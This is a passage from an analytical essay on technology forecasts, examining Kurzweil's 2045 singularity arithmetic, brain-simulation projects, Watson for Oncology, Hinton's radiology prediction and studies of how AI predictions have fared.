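| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Neurons × connections × calculations at each | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Three brain regions, rounded up | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulation of individual neurons | 10¹⁹ |
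| Carlsmith, 2020 | Review of several methods | Probably no more than 10¹⁵; under 10% chance of more than 10²¹ |

### From one brain to 2045

The date comes from a few lines in the 2005 book. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, and he expected the world to spend $1 trillion (10¹²) a year on computing by 2030, up from about $100 billion when he wrote. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, each year's new computers would add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷, or 10²⁶ cps. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ cps each also total 10²⁶ cps. On these figures, by the early 2030s the computers built each year would match the computing capacity of all human brains combined.

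Kurzweil did not count this as the singularity, because it was not yet "a profound expansion of our intelligence". By the mid-2040s, he wrote, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, so annual spending of still a trillion dollars would buy 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He therefore set the singularity at 2045.

The sum is correct, but it requires very fast growth. Kurzweil does not calculate the rate in the book. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is a billionfold rise, which takes about 30 doublings. If the early 2030s means 2032, those doublings must fit into 13 years, so computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months. If it doubled every two years, 30 doublings would take 60 years, and it would reach the same threshold in about 2092.

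Kurzweil's other figures imply slower growth than this. In the same chapter, he says that if his estimate for the brain were a billion times too low, the singularity would come about 21 years later, which implies a doubling every eight or nine months. At that rate, a billionfold rise that starts in 2032 would end in 2053.

Kurzweil also writes that $1,000 of computing will match a thousand human brains by 2030. That would be 10¹⁹ cps, a hundred times the early-2030s figure he uses to calculate the 2045 date. He expects $1,000 of computing to exceed the power of all human brains by 2050, a few years too late for his calculation. Special-purpose chips might explain part of the mismatch, because Kurzweil thought that these chips, along with borrowed time on idle computers, could raise the early-2030s figure to about 10²⁰. Rising from there to 10²⁶ by 2045 takes 20 doublings, or one about every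 eight months.

### How fast computing has become cheaper

Actual prices have fallen much more slowly. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Researchers run most AI programs on these chips. They found that the number of operations per second a dollar bought had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, Kurzweil's 30 doublings would take 75 years.

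Kurzweil's forecast for a single brain has fared better, though how much better depends on which operations are counted. In 2005 he thought $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one brain, by 2025 on the existing trend and by about 2020 with some shortcuts. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit operations per second. That is 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, or 1/200 of his forecast. Nvidia claims about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the card's lowest-precision arithmetic, which is often good enough for neural networks. On that measure, $1,000 buys about a sixth of what he forecast.

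The second comparison may be fairer, because the 2001 essay's curve for the years after 2000 is based on the simple calculations of a neural network, which Kurzweil expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. If prices keep halving every two and a half years, the sixfold gap will close in about 2031 and the 200-fold gap in the mid-2040s. Moravec's lower target of 10¹⁴ for $1,000 by about 2030 looks achievable by either comparison.

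### Why the growth rate matters more than the brain estimate

The time until a machine reaches a given speed equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. An error in the brain estimate only adds or removes a few doublings. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing as expected, the machine needs 3.3 more doublings, whether the original estimate was 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally.

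| Doubling time | Delay if the brain needs ten times more | Time for a billionfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 30 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 60 years |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 75 years |

Kurzweil was therefore right that his conclusion did not depend on a precise estimate of the brain's computing power, provided that growth was as fast as he thought. He says that even a thousandfold error would delay the singularity by "only about eight years". With a doubling time of two and a half years, the same error would delay it by 25 years, and the millionfold gap between Carlsmith's two figures would shift the date by about 50. Disagreements about the brain therefore matter more when growth is slower. Some later forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, have based their forecasts on the computing power needed to train an AI system instead of the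 power needed to run one.

The threshold of a billion is open to a similar question. AI Impacts, which reconstructed the argument step by step, finds it unclear why a billion times humanity's computing power would transform the world when an amount equal to humanity's would not. The number might instead mark the latest point by which something disruptive should have happened. If a million times were enough, Kurzweil's date would be about four years earlier if computing power doubled every five months, and 20 years earlier if it doubled every two years.

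AI Impacts lists smaller gaps too. Kurzweil compares all existing brains with the computers made in one year, when he should count all the computers in use. This matters little if computers last only a few years. He also lists advantages machines have over people, such as accurate memory and the ability to work at full capacity all the time, but a machine can have those advantages and still be worse overall.

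### The software objection

Kurzweil's forecast depended on software as well as hardware speed. In a talk in Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that the software was "more controversial". He mainly expected the software to come from scientists copying the brain's methods. He claimed that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were growing at about the same rate, and that working models followed soon after the data. He expected researchers to finish copying the brain's methods by the late 2020s.

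The brain models Kurzweil cited were real but small. The Texas simulation of the cerebellum learned to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye, much as people and animals do, and lost this ability in a similar way when researchers removed parts of the simulation. Models of vision were less advanced. Kurzweil reported preliminary models of two visual areas and said that 36 others had yet to be studied more closely.

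In October 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's timetable in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They thought the singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming" (Allen and Greaves, 2011). Meeting the timetable would require scientific understanding of the brain to accelerate massively, and they saw no sign of that.

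According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that researchers could get the software for human-level AI only by understanding the brain in detail, finding some way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045.

Their central idea, the "complexity brake", was that as scientists look more closely at a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Each advance then makes the next one harder, which is the opposite of Kurzweil's law. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with birds. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how the parts work together. Similarly, a complete scan of a brain would not show how it thinks.

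The neuroscientist David Linden had made a related criticism that July in an essay for Boing Boing (2011). He accepted that biologists were collecting data at a tremendous rate. One project, for example, had mapped where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. But he thought the key ideas in his field still came slowly, from "stubbornly linear small science". If so, Kurzweil was wrong to measure progress by counting scans and databases.

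In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read the book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Allen had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics and will hold only until it stops. Kurzweil compared it to the behaviour of a gas, which is predictable even though the path of each molecule is not. The comparison is weaker because the doubling time has not held up as well as the gas laws.

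He had a better argument about complexity, which he had already used in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. There he estimated that the human genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. Describing the connections in a brain takes about a million times more data, so the genome cannot specify each one. It must contain fairly compact instructions for producing a partly random network, which experience then organises. On this view, researchers only have to find those instructions.

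Kurzweil's argument answers the claim that the brain is too complicated ever to understand, but it does not give a date. Even a short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from its results. Kurzweil also attributes much of the brain's organisation to experience, so the machine would have to learn as well.

Researchers have not reverse-engineered the brain, so Allen and Greaves were right about the method Kurzweil favoured. But language models have gained many human abilities by another route, the one Allen and Greaves described as building from scratch. Kurzweil had mentioned something like it as an alternative in 2001. He predicted that computers would be able to read and understand text by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read "all of the world's literature". That was a better guess about the software than reverse-engineering the brain, on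 which he based most of his case.

### Medicine on the same curve

Kurzweil treated medicine as a branch of information technology. His favourite example was the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics said that sequencing the genome would take thousands of years at the speed then possible. Researchers finished in about fifteen years because sequencing kept getting faster. Kurzweil expected the development of treatments to speed up in the same way once biologists could handle disease and ageing as problems of information.

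In 2005 he described life extension as "a bridge to a bridge to a bridge". He thought people should use existing medical knowledge, including diet and supplements, to stay alive until biotechnology could do more, and that biotechnology would then keep them alive until nanotechnology arrived. He followed this plan himself, writing that he was "aggressively reprogramming" his own biochemistry. In the book, an invented character from the year 2104 recalls that the biotechnology revolution got going around 2014 and nanotechnology around 2024.

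The last stage depended on nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. In 2001 he expected the technology to be viable by 2030. Billions of nanobots would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its structure from the inside. Others would repair the body and slow ageing, and later models would connect neurons to computers. He therefore expected nanobots both to provide the software for human-level AI and to end most disease. No such robot is in medical use. A delay would weaken both forecasts, although AI researchers have managed without nanobots so far.

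Kurzweil now talks more about longevity escape velocity, the hypothetical point at which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy each year. He told the Guardian in 2024 that he expected to reach it in the early 2030s, and in an October 2025 lecture at MIT he estimated about 2032.

Kurzweil's genome example shows that sequencing became cheap because engineers improved the machines that read DNA, which is a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Knowing a patient's genes does not cure the patient, and a faster computer does not shorten the years that doctors must follow people in a clinical trial. Kurzweil has never produced a curve for cures comparable to the one he drew for computing.

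### The dates he has kept and moved

Kurzweil has kept both of his main dates but changed what he expects in 2045. In 2005 he predicted machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. By 2024 he was predicting a millionfold increase in each person's intelligence. The first figure is for all machines and the second is for one person, but the newer prediction is much easier to meet with the computing power now expected.

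His predictions for years before 2045 have had mixed results. The German computing magazine Computerwoche printed a list of them, including one that a computer would be able to simulate the entire human brain in 2025.

| Forecast | Date Kurzweil gave | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches his figure for one brain | About 2010 | Roughly right: Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011 |
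| $1,000 buys the power of one brain | 2020 to 2025 | Missed |
| A computer can simulate the entire brain | 2025 | Missed |
| A machine passes a strict Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Medical nanobots | By about 2030 | Open, with none in use |
| Longevity escape velocity | Early 2030s | Open |
| Singularity | 2045 | Open |

In 2010 Ray Kurzweil graded the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, for a total of 86%. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes this figure and adds that some independent estimates are much lower. Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who studied famous AI predictions, asked volunteers to grade the same set, and they rated fewer than half true. When he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half false.

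Much of the gap comes from how generously the grader reads each prediction. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE Spectrum, gives the example of Kurzweil's forecast that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, since people still carried computers around. It was right if it only meant that devices would get smaller and more popular, but hardly anyone would have disagreed with that. The article criticizes many of his predictions for having so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

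The commentary *Halfway to the Singularity* explains the misses differently. It argues that Kurzweil is good at spotting the direction of a technology, but few trends keep the same pace for twenty years, and he is less skilled at judging whether people will accept an invention. That would explain why his predictions for 2019 were less accurate than those for 2009. It is also a reason to trust his prediction for 2029, which is now close, more than his prediction for 2045.

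### The bet with Mitch Kapor

The 2029 date is easier to check than most of the others because Kurzweil agreed in advance how to test it. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 through the Long Now Foundation, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He argued that people learn from having bodies, feelings and relationships, and that a machine could not learn the same things from reading.

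The rules call for three judges, three human contestants and one computer. Each judge interviews all four contestants by typed messages for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the contestants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the human contestants.

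Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much shorter test for their 2025 paper. Each participant exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included for comparison, 23% of the time. Participants identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 27% of the time, so it easily met Turing's target of no more than 70%.

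GPT-4.5 did much worse without the persona, at 36%, so its success depended partly on the persona. A judge in the Kapor bet would have two hours to see through it, and could ask the machine to learn something new or return to something it said an hour earlier. The judges could also be people who know how language models tend to fail.

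## Popular belief, brain simulation and medical AI, 2005–2022

Kurzweil's date reached a mass audience in February 2011, ten months after Pew's survey, when TIME printed "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on its cover. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* reported that every edition from the US to the South Pacific had the same cover, and called it the most mainstream endorsement of the singularity so far. Around the same time, scientists and companies were promising parts of the same future by dates close enough to check.

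### TIME's cover and the mixing of dates

Lev Grossman's article was more careful than the cover. In the excerpts quoted in Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*, Grossman distinguishes Kurzweil's date for human-level AI from his date for the singularity. In another passage, which the Foresight Institute quotes, Grossman concedes that these ideas might one day look as dated as Disney's Tomorrowland.

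The cover, however, put immortality in 2045. Kurzweil had calculated that year from the price of computing, without considering ageing or disease. Anyone who saw only the cover would have mistaken a forecast about computers for one about medicine. *In the Year 9595*, a Scientific American column about an October 2011 conference, also lists both immortality and superhuman computing as things Kurzweil expected in 2045.

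Other writers confused Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, with his date for the singularity, 2045. Big Think defined the singularity as the time when AI overtakes human intelligence, which Kurzweil expected much earlier. The Week made the same mistake in its subheading, although the list underneath gave the right date for computers that think like people. *Humans Could Live For 1,000 Years by 2050* (Wagh, 2026) makes the reverse mistake, saying that Kurzweil expected the singularity by 2029 and a merger of humans and machines by 2045.

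### The 2045 Initiative

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian who had made his money in web publishing, founded the 2045 Initiative in the same month as the TIME cover. He planned to move people's minds into artificial bodies in four stages.

| Stage | Due | Goal | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar A | 2020 | A person controls a humanoid robot by thought and feels some of what it senses | Missed, though parts of it exist |
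| Avatar B | 2025 | Surgeons transplant a living human brain into a robot | Missed |
| Avatar C | 2035 | A person's mind is copied into an artificial brain | Open |
| Avatar D | 2045 | The mind lives in a body like a hologram | Open |

Avatar A was the most realistic stage. UPI (2013) reported that early mind-controlled robots already existed when Itskov presented the plan in New York. Since then, paralysed people with brain implants have moved robotic arms and, in some experiments, felt touch through them. But nobody can occupy an android, as Itskov expected by 2020, and no surgeon has come close to achieving Avatar B.

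Funding was a problem from the start. In 2012 Itskov wrote to all 1,226 people on the Forbes list of billionaires, telling them that his research could free them from disease, old age and death. According to Digital Trends' *How one Russian millionaire wants to save the world … with immortal cyborgs*, none of them publicly gave anything. The scientists associated with the project included Marvin Minsky and the Harvard geneticist George Church, but Church complained that the plan left too many steps unconnected to be a real road map.

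Itskov still kept to his target date. In 2016 he said he was "100 per cent confident" that he could make it possible for everyone to live forever within 30 years, according to The Independent. A recent Russian article, NEWS.ru's *Таблетки от старости, бессмертные аватары* ("Pills against old age, immortal avatars"), gives 2030 for the first stage, ten years later than the original plan, but cites no source. The Conversation's *How uploading our minds to a computer might become possible* says that 2045 is unlikely and that reproducing a human brain in a computer could take 100 years.

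Avatar C required a working computer model of a human brain. When Itskov drew up his plan, a well-known neuroscientist had already promised to build one by 2019.

### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). In an early profile, Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he said the project was "probably going to outlive all of us." But in July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that his team could simulate the human brain within ten years. On the tenth anniversary of that talk, in 2019, Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* concluded that he had not succeeded.

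Markram tried to simulate the brain by building it up from its cells. His team used fine electrodes to record the electrical behaviour of single neurons in thin slices of young rats' brains, and traced the neurons' shapes. They sorted the neurons into types and wrote a mathematical model of each. Software then packed thousands of these model neurons into a virtual piece of cortex, the brain's outer layer, and connected them wherever their branches came close enough. A supercomputer ran the simulation by dividing each neuron into short segments and recalculating the voltage in every segment in time steps of a fraction of a millisecond.

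The connection rules saved an enormous amount of work, because nobody had to map every synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another). They also made much of the wiring a statistical guess. Such a guess may reproduce the general rhythm of activity in a piece of tissue, but a person's memories and skills presumably depend on which neurons are connected and how strongly.

In 2015 Markram and his colleagues published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. It reproduced some activity patterns that biologists had seen in living tissue. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. Other neuroscientists questioned whether size was the right goal. In Futurism's *Oversold Science*, which wrongly calls the rat neurons mouse neurons, Anne Churchland of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory says that she could do her work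 with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons and does not see what 70 billion would add.

Markram had objected to judging a simulation by its number of neurons. In November 2009 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain and won a major computing prize for it. Markram accused him of "mass deception" in an open letter that Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes. Modha's simulation had over a billion neurons, but each was a simple unit without the branching structure of a real cell. Markram's objection was fair, because neither the number of neurons nor their detail shows that a model thinks like a cat. It also applied to his own ten-year promise, which included no test of what the finished brain should be able to do.

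### The Human Brain Project

The European Commission nevertheless chose Markram's proposal for one of its largest research programmes. The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 and was to last ten years. The aim stated in its proposal was "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". According to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, Markram also made a medical case, saying that mental disorders affected two billion people, that existing drugs for them were largely empirical, and that he could come up with "very concrete solutions".

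The project ran into trouble within a year. Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July 2014, European neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reported 154 signatures that morning. Three days later there were over 500, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), and the total eventually passed 750.

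The signatories said the project was not "well-conceived or implemented" and threatened to boycott it. They complained about secretive decisions, but their main scientific objection was that biologists needed to learn much more about the brain before anyone could usefully simulate it, even with a bigger computer.

A committee of 27 specialists then reviewed the project and, in March 2015, told its leadership to choose concrete goals achievable in the time available and to bring back cognitive neuroscience. The project's board had already voted to replace Markram's three-person committee with a larger body. The new aim was useful but much smaller. The World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) describes it as an "information hub" that would give neuroscientists data, models and computing tools.

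The European Commission had promised about €1 billion. By the time the Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, it had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, the Commission's expert review by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), describes the whole €607 million as EU funding. That appears to be a mistake, because the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* says the figure includes contributions from partners.

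The Human Brain Project did not produce a simulated human brain, but its more than 500 researchers published over 3,000 papers. They made a three-dimensional atlas of over 200 brain areas, including six in the prefrontal cortex that nobody had identified before. They also modelled part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. The project's online platform, EBRAINS, holds over a thousand datasets, and in 2024 the European Commission gave it another €38 million to continue until 2026.

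The project came closest to a medical benefit with a model for epilepsy surgery. Surgeons can sometimes stop seizures by removing the brain tissue where they start, but that tissue is difficult to find. The model uses a few equations to describe the average activity of each region of the patient's brain, rather than simulating individual neurons. A brain scan shows how strongly the regions are connected. Researchers then adjust how excitable each region is in the model until the simulated seizures resemble the patient's recorded ones. The most excitable regions are the likely source.

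EPINOV, a trial of the method, began in June 2019 and recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for its results when they finished their review in July 2024. They were very positive about the project as a whole, but they were writing for its funder and mostly judged it on the research tools that had become its goal after 2015. They still conceded that linking the smallest scales of the brain to behaviour was "still in its early phase".

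Scientists who worked on the project blamed its lack of focus. Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough after ten years of work. Yves Frégnac, who stayed, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, doubted that the project would have won its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached". Blue Brain itself closed at the end of 2024.

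### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson offered a faster route to medical results because it did not depend on understanding the brain. Watson answered questions by searching large amounts of text, and it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in the same month as the TIME cover. IBM soon began adapting it for cancer. In October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it would use Watson in a mission to end cancer, starting with leukaemia.

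IBM developed Watson for Oncology, its main medical AI product, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into recommended, worth considering, and not recommended, with journal articles to support its choices. Sloan Kettering's specialists trained it largely on their own preferences, by writing up imaginary patients and specifying what they would prescribe. Many people assumed instead that Watson had found the best treatments by analyzing research and the records of thousands of patients.

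In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described Watson's training. Watson had learned from 635 cases of lung cancer but only 106 of ovarian cancer, and for some types of cancer just one or two doctors had supplied the recommendations. The documents mentioned "unsafe and incorrect" advice. In one example, Watson suggested a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering said the patient was hypothetical and had been used to test the system, and STAT found no evidence that the advice had harmed anyone. The example shows that Watson made a dangerous mistake in testing, but not how often it made such mistakes in hospitals.

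MD Anderson's project was a separate system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, built on the same technology. University of Texas auditors reported in November 2016 that the hospital had paid outside companies $62.1 million for it, including $39.2 million to IBM under a contract that began at $2.4 million. Doctors were not using the system with patients, and it did not work with the hospital's new electronic records. The auditors criticised how MD Anderson had bought the system but said they were not judging its scientific merit. Their report is therefore good evidence of waste, but it offers little evidence about whether the software could choose treatments.

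Several hospitals measured how often Watson for Oncology agreed with their own doctors. In 2018, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues at Manipal Hospitals in India reported 93% agreement between Watson and a panel of specialists on 638 breast cancer cases. They counted a match if the panel's choice of treatment was in either of Watson's top two groups. Agreement was only 73% at first. The panel then reviewed the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, to allow for newer treatments, and changed many of its choices. It did not review the cases where they had agreed, so the agreement rate could only go up.

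Agreement was much lower elsewhere. At a South Korean hospital, Watson's first-choice treatments matched the doctors' in about 49% of 656 colon cancer cases. In a Chinese study of 362 patients, agreement was 96% for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer. East Asian doctors see far more stomach cancer than American doctors do and treat it with different drugs. Watson was trained on the practices of one New York hospital, so its recommendations were bound to differ from theirs.

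Another flaw in these studies was that they measured Watson's agreement with doctors rather than its effect on patients. A system that always agrees with good doctors adds nothing to their decisions, and one that disagrees might be better or worse. IBM needed trials to show that patients lived longer or suffered less when doctors used Watson, but it never published one. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for just over $1 billion. It had spent about $4 billion on acquisitions to build the business.

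Watson failed for some of the same reasons as MYCIN. Specialists had to enter their knowledge by hand and keep it up to date, and doctors had to type in facts that were already in the patient's notes. Watson could search text quickly, but it was poor at understanding the abbreviations and half-sentences in doctors' notes. Language models now read such notes far better, so this part of the failure was due to the limits of 2010s technology. But nobody has yet collected reliable evidence about which treatment is best for many cancer patients, and a system that reads better can't make up for that.

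### Hinton and the radiologists

Radiology looked easier to automate. Radiologists examine X-rays and other scans for signs of disease, and in 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Researchers train such a network by showing it many labelled images and adjusting its connections until its outputs match the labels, so they don't have to write down what a tumour looks like.

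At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff but has not looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

The first results seemed to support him. In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford trained a network called CheXNet on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. On a test of 420 images, it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. The following year John Zech and colleagues found that their own pneumonia networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. The networks could identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly, and their predictions relied partly on this. Because pneumonia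 was much more common at some hospitals than at others, this raised their test scores without helping to diagnose patients.

By 2021 hospitals were using AI for particular tasks, such as flagging possible strokes, but no system could outperform radiologists across the full range of their work. Hinton's shorter deadline had passed, and his longer one expires in November 2026. He was wrong about employment. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, 4% more than in 2024. Average pay had risen to $520,000, and vacancies were at an all-time high. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton made his prediction.

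His claim about performance has proved more accurate. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

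Finding more cancers is not always good, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, often because screening missed them. In the final results, published in January 2026, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI was no worse on this measure. The trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die. A radiologist also read every mammogram in the AI group, so the results support using AI to assist radiologists, but the trial didn't test replacing them.

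AI did worse on unusual cases. In September 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues published a test of 50 difficult scans from across radiology. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, ahead of the trainees. AI was improving so fast that the 2025 results are a poor guide to how it would compare with radiologists a year later.

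A system that read every scan better than a radiologist would still do only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, supervise scans, perform procedures and teach. When reading becomes faster, hospitals may order more scans, which can increase demand for radiologists. Regulators and insurers have also been reluctant to let software work alone, so radiologists may keep some tasks for a while after machines become better at them.

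Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to read most scans within a few years. That forecast is sensible, but it replaces the old one rather than clarifying it, since he would have had no reason to tell medical schools to stop training radiologists if he had expected them to work with AI.

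### Two promises from September 2016

On 20 September 2016, two months before Hinton's talk, Britain's *Daily Telegraph* reported that Microsoft would "solve" cancer within ten years by reprogramming diseased cells. The next day Priscilla Chan, a paediatrician, and her husband Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said they wanted to help scientists cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century.

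The newspaper was mostly responsible for the deadline attributed to Microsoft. The company's own article also used the word "solve", in quotation marks, but set no date. The ten-year figure came from Andrew Phillips, who led a biology group at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge. He told the *Telegraph* that in five to ten years it might be technically possible to build a molecular system that detects disease. The system would work like a tiny computer inside the body, checking cells for signs of cancer. Detecting cancer falls well short of curing it, and a system that is technically possible may not be ready for doctors to use.

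On either reading, the ten years ended in September 2026. Cancer remains unsolved, and the American Cancer Society expected it to kill about 626,000 people in the US in 2026. Treatment had improved, however. Among Americans diagnosed with cancer between 2015 and 2021, 70% survived at least five years, after allowing for deaths from other causes. Microsoft's cell programming did not contribute to the long-term progress, which came mostly from drugs, earlier diagnosis and the decline in smoking.

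Another Microsoft project from that year, InnerEye, did reach patients. It used machine learning to outline tumours on scans, and Microsoft later released the software for anyone to use. Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge used it to build a tool that marks which tissue radiotherapy should hit and which it should avoid. Specialists check the result, and the hospital says they can plan treatment about two and a half times faster than before. This helps cancer patients start treatment sooner, but it is far from solving cancer.

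Chan and Zuckerberg gave themselves much more time and an easier target. Under their wording, a disease that doctors can manage but not cure still counts as a success, so HIV and type 1 diabetes already partly qualify. They pledged $3 billion over ten years, including $600 million for Biohub, a research centre in San Francisco. The full pledge came to about $300 million a year, roughly 1% of what the US National Institutes of Health was spending at the time. They planned to fund tools for other scientists, such as a catalogue of the body's cell types, so even a great success would be hard to credit to them.

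In November 2025 the couple made Biohub the main focus of their giving and turned it towards AI models of cells and proteins. They said that advances in AI might make their goal possible much sooner than the end of the century, but they did not name a new year. They also spoke of curing or preventing disease and left out "manage", which made the goal harder. The plan was nine years old and had not yet ended any disease.

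## Why predictions of human-level AI have missed

Simon, Markram and Hinton each had their own reasons for the dates they chose, so their cases don't show whether forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. To find out, researchers have collected many predictions of human-level AI and looked for patterns. The best-known study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), found that people most often expected AI in 15 to 25 years. It also found that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but that result turned out to depend on a misread spreadsheet.

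### The 95 predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected the data for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Many, such as arguments that AI was impossible, gave no date. Armstrong and Sotala interpreted 95 of them as predicting when a machine would have roughly human abilities.

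Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2041" would become 2030. When a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year, and for a survey he used the median expert's answer. A few people had predicted machines somewhat below human level or far above it. He left their dates unchanged because there were about as many of each.

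Interpreting vaguely worded predictions required guesswork. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, because "within" looks like a range. People who use these two phrases probably mean much the same thing.

The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Human-level AI can have only one first arrival date, so most of these forecasters must be wrong by many years. But the predictions also clustered, with 34 of the 95 (36%) giving a date 16 to 25 years after they were made.

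Armstrong and Sotala then divided the predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Among the expert predictions, 34% placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the non-expert ones. They found a similar pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably contained the same errors as the failed ones.

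### The 2016 correction

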